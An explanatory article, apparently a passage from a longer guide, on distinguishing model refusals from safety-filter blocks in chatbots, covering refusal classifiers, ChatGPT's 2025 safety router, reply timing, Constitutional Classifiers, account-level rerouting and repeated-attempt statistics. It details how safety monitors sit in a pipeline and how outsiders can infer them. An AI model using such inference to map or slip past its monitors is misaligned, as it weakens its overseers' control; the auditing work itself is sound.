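| Trained classifier (SORRY-Bench) | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 90.0% |
| Trained classifier (WildGuard) | *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 96.3% |
| Phrases, then a language model | Khorramrouz and Levy | about 92% |
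| Language model (GPT-5.5) | Li and colleagues | 95% |

The percentages come from different sets of replies, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, phrase matching missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. The two higher figures from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cover only replies on which the human annotators agreed, which were presumably easier to classify. In Khorramrouz and Levy's sample, 86% of replies were full refusals, so a program that always answered "full refusal" would have been right 86% of the time. Their system found only 42% of the partial refusals, which the human annotators also often disagreed about.

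Accuracy also varies by language. For *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers checked a language model's labels in five Indic languages. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four languages but only 0.56 in Telugu. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu.

Even a perfect refusal classifier could not show whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, because it would give the same label to the model's own refusal and a filter's stored block message. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two by searching for exact copies of the filter's sentence, which they knew because they ran the filter. They warn that a search for similar sentences would count some of the model's own refusals as blocks. An outsider usually has to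 guess which sentence the filter uses.

On a test bed, Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, told guardrail blocks from model refusals with an average F1 score of 98%. F1 combines precision P, the share of replies labelled as blocks that really are blocks, with recall R, the share of real blocks that the method finds:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Experimenters can calculate P and R only if they know which layer produced each reply. They can check this on a test bed, where they know the parts, but an outsider studying an unfamiliar product cannot. The product may contain several filters or use a model to write its block messages. It may also change without warning. AWS, for example, automatically updates the models behind its filters.

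A method's precision and F1 score also depend on the proportion of blocks in the sample. Suppose a method finds 98% of blocks and mislabels 2% of model refusals as blocks. With equal numbers of each, its precision is 98%. But if only 50 of a product's 1,000 refusals to help are blocks, a method with the same error rates correctly labels 49 of them and mislabels 19 model refusals as blocks. Its precision falls to 72% and its F1 score to 83%.

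### ChatGPT's safety router in September 2025

In September 2025, many ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that its tone changed on emotional topics. They valued GPT-4o for its warmth, and the new replies felt more like those of GPT-5, which many found cold. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that some users compared the newer models to a therapist trying too hard to stay emotionally distant.

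The shift in tone was good evidence that something had changed, but ChatGPT's tone had shifted for other reasons that year. In spring, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. After releasing GPT-5 in August, the company adjusted that model to sound warmer. New weights, a new system prompt or a switch to another model could each have explained the September replies. The change mainly affected emotional topics, but training and instructions can also target particular topics, so this didn't show which was the cause.

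On 27 September, some users reported evidence beyond tone, saying that data sent to their browsers showed messages going to a different model. The next day Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges in which GPT-5 was selected. The data for rerouted messages recorded an automatic switch and listed the model that answered as "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented.

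Lex also tried to infer the trigger. A plain request to condense the last reply stayed with GPT-5. A similar request that began with praise and addressed the chatbot as "Nexus", a name Lex had given it, went to the safety model. Lex concluded that the router was policing emotional attachment to the chatbot. But the second request added both the praise and the name, and a single pair of requests can't show which mattered or whether either did.

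Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September to the reactions to GPT-4o's replies, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router, which could move conversations on "sensitive and emotional topics" to a reasoning model or GPT-5. The router worked message by message, each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. No on-screen notice marked a switch. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users couldn't turn the routing off.

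OpenAI had announced a narrower version weeks earlier, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September. It promised that it would soon send some conversations showing "acute distress" to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The stated purpose was to give more helpful replies.

Users could tell from the tone only that something had changed. The browser data pointed to a router, though Lex's sample covered GPT-5 and not GPT-4o. OpenAI connected the router to the complaints about GPT-4o and explained what was meant to trigger it and what it was for, which users couldn't have established from the tone. OpenAI didn't give the exact rule for rerouting. Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" covers much more than acute distress, and Lex's rerouted messages included simple expressions of affection.

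A later post on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), reported that GPT-4o's emotional range had flattened since about 9 October for both ChatGPT subscribers and API customers. The router Turley had described was in ChatGPT, so it would not obviously account for the change in API replies.

In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, another subscriber complained of being stuck on a restricted GPT-5 whatever the topic. Customer support blamed the safety routing test, but Turley had said switches were temporary. The conversation may have kept triggering the router, or a software fault may have kept the user on the wrong model. The replies could have sounded the same in either case.

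## What does the timing of a reply show?

Timing can show that something besides ordinary text generation happened, but it seldom shows what. Many things delay a reply, and a safety check can make a refusal arrive sooner in one product and later in another. To interpret the timing, an observer has to know or guess when the product runs its checks.

### Where the time goes

A message first crosses the network to the provider, where it may wait in a queue for a free machine. The model then processes its whole input, including the system prompt and the earlier conversation, which takes longer when the text is longer. Engineers call the delay before the first piece of the reply the time to first token. After that, the model generates text at a roughly steady pace. Most chat products stream the reply, displaying each piece as soon as it is ready. Reasoning models generate tokens that the user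 doesn't see, or sees only in summary, before they begin the visible answer.

Let N be the time spent on the network, Q the wait in the queue, C the length of any check that must finish before the model starts, and P the time the model takes to read the prompt. Let h be the number of hidden reasoning tokens, n the number of visible tokens and d the time per token. If nothing interrupts the stream, then:

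time of first visible token = N + Q + C + P + h × d

time of last visible token = time of first visible token + (n − 1) × d

An observer can work out d by timing both moments and counting the visible tokens, and can estimate N by testing their own connection. But they can find only the sum of Q, C, P and h × d, not the individual values. If the first word comes two seconds later than usual, the cause could be a longer queue, an extra safety check, or 100 more hidden tokens at 50 tokens per second.

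### Checks at different points

The timing of a reply depends heavily on where the check sits, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the network takes 0.1 seconds in total, the queue 0.2 seconds and reading the prompt 0.4 seconds. The model then writes 50 tokens a second, with no hidden reasoning. A full answer has 300 tokens, and a refusal by the model has 15. A check on the request takes 0.3 seconds, and a check on a finished reply takes 0.5 seconds.

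| When the check runs | Allowed answer | Block | Refusal by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model starts | Streams from 1.0 to 7.0 s | Stock sentence at 0.6 s | Streams from 1.0 to 1.3 s |
| Alongside the model | Streams from 0.7 to 6.7 s | Stock sentence at 0.6 s | Streams from 0.7 to 1.0 s |
| On the finished reply, before display | Appears whole at 7.2 s | Stock sentence at 7.2 s | Appears whole at 1.5 s |
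| On each piece during the stream | Streams from 0.7 to 6.7 s | Text starts at 0.7 s and stops midway | Streams from 0.7 to 1.0 s |
| After display | Streams from 0.7 to 6.7 s | Full text by 6.7 s, withdrawn at 7.2 s | Streams from 0.7 to 1.0 s |

Whether a very fast refusal comes from a filter depends on when the product runs the filter. If the product checks requests before the model starts, the block arrives 0.7 seconds before the model could have finished refusing. If the product holds back the finished reply to check it, the block arrives 5.7 seconds after the model's own refusal would have, because the model has to write the whole forbidden answer before the filter can reject it. A quick refusal in that second kind of product therefore comes from the model.

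A check that runs alongside the model adds no delay if it finishes before the model's opening words are ready. If it took two seconds instead of 0.3, the product would have to hold back those words or show them and then remove them. Removing them would look to the user like the result of a check that runs after display.

Published designs combine several of these arrangements. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system with one classifier for the request and another for the reply. The second rescores the reply after every token and stops the stream if a score passes a threshold. The system's requirements included a short time to first token and uninterrupted streaming, for the user's experience. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, instead describes a classifier that first assesses the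 prompt alone and then reads the reply in batches of tokens, along with the prompt. Either system could block a request before any text appears or cut off an answer in the middle.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a policy error may also interrupt a streamed reply from the company's API if OpenAI has agreed not to retain the customer's data. OpenAI warns that its safeguards for the API differ from those in Codex, its programming agent. The timing of blocks in one therefore may not hold in the other, even for the same model.

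A stream that stops in mid-sentence is the most informative of these patterns. Models normally finish their sentences, so the break suggests that something outside the model caused it, though a dropped connection or a limit on reply length would have the same effect. The stopping point is weaker evidence of what triggered the filter. When Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack an early version of their system, a software bug let some participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. At 50 tokens a second, that is up to about two and a half seconds of text that played no part in triggering the classifier.

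Some checks don't affect the timing of a reply. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip design for running language models, reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its safety reasoning model asynchronously, so the reply doesn't wait for the model to judge whether the content is safe. Such a check could still lead to a later warning or restriction, which the user would have no reason to connect with the reply.

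### How much work the checks add

Sharma and colleagues reported that Anthropic's 2025 classifier system added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a figure of roughly 1% for the 2026 system if it were applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues cut the compute needed in steps. The classifier that reads prompt and reply together was harder to fool than the older pair but used about 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which used about a third as much compute, and sent on only the exchanges it flagged, about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average exchange then takes 0.33 units for the first stage and 0.10 for the second. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the total, which is the share they report. In the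 final version, a probe (a simple formula applied to the model's activations) replaces the first-stage classifier and uses almost no compute.

None of these figures measures delay. If a company runs a classifier on separate machines while the model writes, even 23.7% more computing need not make anyone wait. A check that needs little computing can still cause a delay if everything else has to stop for it. Rare long waits also have little effect on an average. To use invented numbers again, a check that adds 20 seconds to one request in 200 raises the average by only a tenth of a second.

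The newer design probably leaves an outsider with less to measure, because most requests go through only the probe, which needs no separate pass over the text. An exchange that goes on to the second stage might take longer, but the delay would be a poor sign that a block was coming. The final system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic. If it sent about 10% of exchanges to the second stage, as the version without probes did, 199 of every 200 of those exchanges would have passed.

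OpenAI also uses two stages. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns the reply to a risk category and determines whether the user can safely see it. If the reply is held until then, a harmless question about passwords could take longer to answer than an equally hard question about spreadsheets. The delay would show that the product had detected the topic, but a user could easily mistake it for suspicion.

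### What else changes the delay

Heavy load is the most obvious other explanation for a slow or failed reply. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI ran short of capacity for GPT-5.2 for about 105 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). Conversations failed for paying ChatGPT users, and the company turned some requests away while it brought more machines into service. Pingoru (2026), a site that records outages, reports that OpenAI identified slower responses from GPT-5.5 for all Codex users on 13 May. A Codex user who had just asked about a security flaw that morning might well have thought the question caused the delay. Load also rises and falls with working hours, so some people have compared Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at different times of day.

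Batching makes a reply's speed depend on other users' requests. To use its chips efficiently, a provider processes many users' requests together and computes the next token for all of them in one step. Larger batches make each step slower, and a very long prompt from one user can delay replies to everyone else on the same machine.

Prompt caching can make a reply start sooner when someone asks the same question again. The provider stores the results of reading a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text, so P shrinks while the model and the filters stay the same. If the company edits an early line of its system prompt, the stored results no longer match, and the next few conversations may start more slowly. OpenAI's engineers had to trace the cause of low cache hit rates around the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, according to a company statement quoted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex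 Is Also Good At Coding*. A low hit rate means that the system reads more prompts from scratch.

The amount of reasoning a model does can affect timing more than all these other factors. At 50 tokens a second, 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens delay the first visible word by 20 seconds. A model may reason at length about a borderline request and then refuse in one line. The user sees a long pause followed by a short refusal, which a slow safety check would also produce.

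The length of the visible reply has the largest effect on total time, and it is the easiest to allow for. An observer can compare replies of similar length or use only the time to first token. API customers can also fix the reasoning effort and often get a count of the tokens used. An app may smooth the stream so that words appear evenly, and then the user can't measure even d reliably.

### OpenAI's slower replies for flagged accounts

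OpenAI confirms in a help page on GPT-5.6, a 2026 model family, that some safety checks make users wait. Codex displays a message that the request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time. If the answer passes, it continues once the check is complete; otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown". API requests may also take longer during a check, though OpenAI mentions no such message for them.

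Either the current exchange or the account's recent history can trigger the extra check. If an account sends many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems regard as potentially risky, every request it sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra may get the check for a time, whatever its subject. A developer who spent the morning on a security audit could face a delay when asking for a soup recipe in the afternoon. OpenAI also planned to apply the history across products, so that activity in Codex could slow down ChatGPT on the same account.

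These rules make it unreliable to compare reply times across topics. If questions about viruses are slow and questions about soup are fast, the virus questions may be getting an extra check. But once the account itself has triggered the checks, both are slow, so the whole service seems slow. A friend with a different account could get a quick answer to the same soup question at the same moment, but neither the user nor the friend could tell from that alone whether the difference came from safety checks, uneven load on the machines or different settings.

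OpenAI may offer to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use the additional check. A user who accepts will probably get an answer sooner, but can't attribute all the time saved to the missing check, because the model has also changed.

### The slow Codex replies of February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same day, warned that automated monitors might affect developers who do security work while OpenAI calibrated its classifiers. Its readers had reason to consider a safeguard as a possible cause if the product began to behave oddly.

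A week later, a Codex subscriber posted a complaint on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers (*Ask HN*, 2026). The subscriber reported working normally since the morning until the model suddenly became much slower in the afternoon and had a "very different feeling". The subscriber then turned on Codex's detailed logs. A record from 20:41 UTC on 12 February listed the model that had just answered as a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2.

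The log entry was far better evidence than the slowness because it included the model's name, whereas the slowness had several possible causes. The record also doesn't establish that there was a delay. Its timestamps show that the response took three seconds, and the post includes no earlier response to compare it with.

The older model may have been slower. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the new model was 25% faster. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it also needed less than half as many tokens as GPT-5.2-Codex for the same tasks. If the old model writes twice as many tokens and each takes 1.25 times as long, a task takes 2.5 times as long. This figure is only a rough guide, because the model in the log is a relative of GPT-5.2-Codex, not the same model. But even a fast classifier can slow down a whole afternoon's work by sending it to a slower model.

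Without the log, load could also have explained the change. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user found the new model about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex and hoped launch-day traffic was the cause. On the afternoon of the Hacker News complaint, OpenAI made a faulty update that caused many ChatGPT requests to fail and affected some Codex operations, and retries then added to the traffic (OpenAI, 2026). The fault began at 21:20 UTC, about 40 minutes after the log entry, so it can't have caused the slowness that prompted the search. Someone who started looking an hour later might have found the outage on OpenAI's status page and looked no further.

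OpenAI's description of the switch to GPT-5.2 fits what the subscriber saw. OpenAI says that legitimate and even unrelated work may occasionally set off its monitors, and that the logs show which model responded. Many of its checks then applied to whole accounts, though it planned to move mostly to checks on single requests. It had added a rerouting notice only to an early test version of its command-line program, with other versions to follow. Users without that version could be switched without notice, although they could find out by turning on the logs.

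It is much less clear how many people the monitors rerouted by mistake. OpenAI expected its safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that forecast covers all rerouting, not just mistakes, and gives no number. In a Hacker News discussion started by usefulposter, one commenter reported second-hand that a bug had caused OpenAI to flag users it shouldn't have, and that the company appeared to have fixed it. The comment gives no count either.

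The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that, on a test set of difficult cases, only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the replies that the reasoning monitor flagged belonged in the risky categories. OpenAI accepted many false alarms to miss fewer dangerous exchanges. These figures make it unsurprising that some rerouted developers were doing harmless work, but they can't show what share were, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for the test.

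A later commenter in *Ask HN* reported that the rerouting had returned even after they verified their identity with OpenAI, and that the difference was now easy to notice. It may have been, but people who check the logs only when a reply feels wrong will find the cases that confirm their impression and miss both the reroutings that felt normal and the slow periods when they had the right model.

### Two clues that share a cause

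The subscriber noticed changes in both speed and feel. A change of model would produce both, and so would a lower reasoning effort. Clues about the same reply often aren't independent, so an observer can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a user gets no help and considers a block by a filter and a refusal by the model equally likely. A canned sentence appears in 95% of blocks and 20% of refusals, so seeing one gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. A fast reply occurs in 90% of blocks and 30% of refusals, which gives a ratio of 3. The user receives a fast canned sentence and multiplies:

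4.75 × 3 = 14.25, so P(block) = 14.25 / 15.25 ≈ 93%

However, a canned refusal is short, and short replies finish quickly whoever writes them. Suppose 85% of the model's canned refusals are fast, while blocks are fast 90% of the time whatever their wording. Once the user has seen the canned sentence, the speed adds a ratio of only 0.90 / 0.85, or 1.06:

4.75 × 1.06 ≈ 5.03, so P(block) = 5.03 / 6.03 ≈ 83%

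Of every 100 refusals by the model, 30 are still fast, including 17 of the 20 canned refusals and 13 of the 80 longer ones. The first calculation applied the overall rate to the canned refusals, so it counted only 6 of the 20 as fast. The user who relied on it would expect to be wrong about one time in 15, but would actually be wrong about one time in six.

The wording alone would have given 4.75 / 5.75, or about 83%, so the speed added almost nothing, although it looked like a strong clue on its own.

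The time to first token duplicates less of the information in the wording, because it doesn't depend directly on the reply's length, but it is a much weaker signal. In the table's second design, where the check runs alongside the model, a block appears at 0.6 seconds and a refusal begins at 0.7. If changes in load and caching give each measurement a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, no single reply could reveal the gap. An observer would need about 200 timings of blocks and 200 of refusals before a difference of 0.1 seconds between the averages reached twice its standard error. They would also need to know beforehand which replies were blocks and which were refusals, and on an account like those described in OpenAI's help page, hundreds of suspicious requests could slow every later reply.

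## What do repeated attempts show?

Repeated attempts can show how often a product refuses a request, but they rarely show which layer is responsible. Models refuse some requests almost every time, and a filter with fixed rules can block a request on one attempt and let it through on the next. It is therefore unsafe to attribute ten refusals out of ten to a filter, or six out of ten to the model, as many people do on the assumption that a filter always gives the same result while a model varies.

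### Ten refusals out of ten

If a model refuses a request with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it refuses all n attempts with probability qⁿ. A model that refuses 90% of the time will refuse all ten of ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If q is 99%, it will refuse all ten about 90% of the time.

A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one answer needs about ln(0.05) / ln(q) attempts:

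| Model's refusal rate | Chance of ten refusals in ten | Attempts for a 95% chance of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about 4 |
| 80% | 11% | about 13 |
| 90% | 35% | about 28 |
| 95% | 60% | about 58 |
| 99% | 90% | about 298 |

A filter that always blocks the request will produce ten refusals in ten attempts. That result is about 1,000 times as probable under such a filter as under a model that refuses half the time. The ratio falls to 2.9 if the model refuses 90% of the time, and to 1.1 if it refuses 99% of the time. An observer who doesn't know the model's usual refusal rate can't tell which ratio applies.

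Repeated attempts narrow down a product's pass rate less than people expect. Suppose a product blocks a request thirty times out of thirty. If its true pass rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. Thirty blocks are therefore still compatible with a product that answers nearly one time in ten. Statisticians often approximate this upper limit as 3/n, where n is the number of attempts.

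### A fixed filter with varying results

An output filter checks what the model has written, and the model writes something different each time. If 60% of the model's drafts score above the filter's threshold, the filter blocks about 60% of attempts, even though it would always treat the same draft the same way.

Microsoft documents that this can happen within a single request. Developers who use its AI service can ask for several replies at once, and the filter may remove some and return the others.

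The number of refusals can't separate this explanation from a model that refuses at random. If an output filter blocks a share b of drafts, the probability of k blocks in n attempts is

C(n, k) × bᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If the model itself refuses with probability b and there is no filter, the formula is the same. Six refusals in ten are equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

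Some filters also give different verdicts on identical input. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Sampling the reasoning again changed 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images. A filter can also fail to check an attempt at all. If Microsoft's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still goes through unfiltered. The developer's data then includes an error message, but a person using the developer's app might never see it.

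Blocks are even harder to interpret when they affect only some of a batch of similar requests. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that 22% of harmless number requests to Claude Fable 5.1 were refused in one run and 31% in another. These refusals contained no text and carried the category "cyber", which suggests a classifier. The requests within a run weren't all identical, so a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text could have produced some of the variation. According to the study, the evidence indicates but does not prove that the decision depended on the prompt rather than the output.

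If a system refuses exactly the same text on some attempts and answers it on others, the refusals could not have come solely from a filter that reads only the request, runs every time and always reaches the same verdict.

### Why identical requests differ at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, so the replies should be identical, but they often aren't. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws, doesn't guarantee identical replies either. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling but not variation in the arithmetic or the serving system.

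The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer loses the 0.1 when it rounds the huge sum.

A test program from Thinking Machines Lab repeats the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics chip and gets exactly the same result each time. The lab argues that the order in which the chip's many processors finish their work, which can be unpredictable, isn't the main reason repeated attempts give different answers. Engineers often give that explanation.

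The usual cause of this variation is that the server processes users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. The software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. The way a server divides up a long prompt, or reuses stored results from an earlier one, can have the same effect. Users can't see any of this, so the variation looks random to them.

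To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the routines for adding numbers with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence for the company's explanation, at least for this model and serving software.

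Consistent replies take longer to generate. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved consistent version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. An outsider usually doesn't know whether a provider has turned on such an option.

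Rounding changes a reply only where two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations, but did not vary when they used more precise arithmetic.

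The same differences may matter when the temperature is above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats them as shifts in the token probabilities used in sampling. Two servers that run the same weights could therefore refuse a borderline request at slightly different rates.

### How often refusals change

A different description of Feynman's birthplace matters little, but a near-tie at the start of a reply can decide whether the model refuses. To measure how often that happens, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full help.

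Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label. At temperature 0, 5–12% did so across the five seeds, compared with 13–24% at temperature 1. Requests about copyrighted material were by far the least stable, perhaps because the models' training was less clear about the limits.

These figures also show how consistent a model can be on its own. Larsen used no system prompt, and the published setup includes no filter. Yet 72–82% of requests received the same label in all 20 attempts, and most of those labels were refusals. Twenty identical outcomes therefore do not prove that a filter was involved.

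Some of the instability came from the labels. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text under all five seeds for 154 requests, but the labelling model still labelled the answers to nine of them inconsistently. Many changes were only between a refusal and partial help. Counting partial help as a refusal lowers the average share of unstable requests from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts to six of them and logged blocks by providers' classifiers separately. Jordan then repeated each refused prompt, except the harmful ones, in four new conversations. Of about 4,500 refusals, 399 went on to the next stage of the study because the new replies were mixed. Some of the others may have had too few clearly labelled replies to qualify, but a model that refused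 once usually didn't give mixed replies over the next four attempts.

A short test can easily miss answers that appear only occasionally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 samples for each combination of model, prompt and temperature. Its estimates of how often models failed to refuse safely started near zero and stabilized only after a moderate number of attempts.

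Scores on whole benchmarks vary too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs of the same safety test on the same model at a temperature of 0.7. The scores differed enough to affect how a researcher might interpret them. An auditor who compares two single runs could mistake this variation for a change in the product.

### Why attempts aren't independent

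All the calculations above assume that attempts are independent of one another. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same assumption but calls it a practical approximation. Rate limits and temporary server conditions can make successive replies resemble one another, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

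A second attempt in the same chat is a different test from the first, because earlier messages can change whether a model complies. Jordan asked nine models for critical opinions about institutions, either immediately or after one harmless factual question on the same topic. Asking the harmless question first reduced compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points overall. Claude Opus 5's compliance fell from 29.3% to 10.8%.

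A new chat doesn't remove the account's history. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, and OpenAI also applies some checks to whole accounts. Someone who sends the same suspicious request fifty times may trigger a stricter filter partway through and then attribute the later blocks to the request alone. Also, if an app saves its answer to a question and returns it whenever the question is repeated, fifty attempts give only one independent result.

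Some users can also keep getting one version of a product while others get another. In August 2025, a fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the share of affected requests reached 16% in the worst hour, up from 0.8%. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so one user could see poor replies repeatedly while another saw none. Anthropic also deploys changes to small groups before everyone else, which can divide users in the same way without any fault.

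The product may also change during the test. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked several chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, xAI's Grok 4 gave scores between 10 and 92 on the web. About two weeks later, its scores were all close to 70, although xAI had documented no version change. Averaging the scores from both periods would have given a misleading picture of each.

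Survey statisticians have a formula for the information lost to this kind of similarity. If a tester makes n attempts in groups of m, and any two results in the same group have correlation ρ, the attempts are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a tester makes thirty attempts on three accounts, ten on each, and the correlation within an account is 0.5. Those attempts are worth about 5.5 independent ones. Thirty blocks out of thirty would then be compatible with a pass rate of roughly 40%, not 10%. If a flag or experiment group decides every result on an account, the correlation is 1 and the tester has only three observations.

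### Designing a repeated test

A tester can remove many of these explanations by planning the attempts. Each precaution deals with some of them and leaves others in place:

| Precaution | What it helps exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New session each time, with saved memory off | Effects of earlier messages | Account flags and stored replies |
| Random order, spread over several days | A rollout or busy period that coincides with one type of request | A change that affects only the topic under test |
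| Matched control requests | A general fault, or a refusal to do that kind of task at all | Any layer that reacts to the topic |
| Several accounts, where the terms allow it | A flag or experiment group on one account | A rule that applies to every account in the test |
| Analysis fixed in advance | Selective counting, labelling or stopping | Every explanation within the product |

Scarso and colleagues used most of these precautions. For web tests, they opened a new chat each time, cleared the browser's stored data between sessions and used two accounts per model. They ran the API tests in random order. As controls, they also asked every model to rate one well-established scientific claim and one discredited claim. The two models that refused to rate the ethnonationalist claim rated both controls, so they weren't refusing all numerical ratings.

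A good control matches the test request in length, format and subject, and differs only in the feature under study. The tester should mix the two kinds of request, because if all the controls run in the morning and all the test requests in the afternoon, an update at noon will look like an effect of that feature. Even with good controls, small differences can arise by chance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, calculated that if four identical models each answered 100 harmful requests, their highest and lowest refusal rates would typically differ by about 8 percentage points.

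When a test uses several accounts, the number of accounts can matter more than the number of attempts on each. A tester learns far more about account flags from five attempts on each of twenty accounts than from fifty on each of two. Where a provider forbids multiple accounts, a tester can ask existing users to take part, though their histories and settings will differ. Sending only a modest number of harmless requests also makes the test itself less likely to trigger a flag.

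The tester should choose the requests, number of attempts and labelling rules before seeing any results. Otherwise, the tester may report a striking pattern that arose by chance. Suppose a model refuses each of 20 requests 80% of the time, and the tester tries each request ten times. There is a 90% chance that the model will refuse at least one request all ten times. If the tester reported only that request, a filter would seem to have blocked it.

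The rules also need to cover unclear replies and failed attempts. Jordan had two models label each reply without showing them the earlier conversation. Jordan counted a reply as compliance only if both models labeled it that way, and excluded no attempts afterwards.

The number of attempts should depend on the size of the difference the tester hopes to detect. In the study by Scarso and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate the claim in 6 of 20 attempts in November 2025 and 3 of 20 in February 2026, both at temperature zero. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would occur about 45% of the time. A tester would need about 120 attempts in each month for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the refusal rate from 30% to 15%. Detecting a hidden change that affects only a few users takes far more attempts.

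Even a carefully designed test leaves several layers as possible causes. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 attempts on the web, but gave it a score of 25 in all 20 attempts through the API. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, and the controls make a general fault unlikely. The web refusals discussed the claim itself, so they probably weren't a stored block message. But the app's system prompt, an inserted reminder, different settings or a different model under the same name could each have produced this result, and another hundred attempts through each route wouldn't show which one did.

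An API customer who can set the temperature can also check whether the refusal rate changes with it. A filter that reads only the request should block it at the same rate at every temperature, while a model's refusals and an output filter's blocks both depend on what the model writes. If the rate clearly changes, an input filter can't be the whole explanation. If it stays at 100%, the cause could be an input filter or a model that refuses at any temperature, as Larsen's models did for most requests.

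## Can notices, error codes and the model's own explanations be trusted?

A provider's notices and error codes are usually the best evidence an outsider has about a single reply, because the provider's software can record which layer acted. But many identify the layer only roughly, and a missing notice proves little. A model's own explanation is much weaker evidence, since the model usually has no access to the layers around it.

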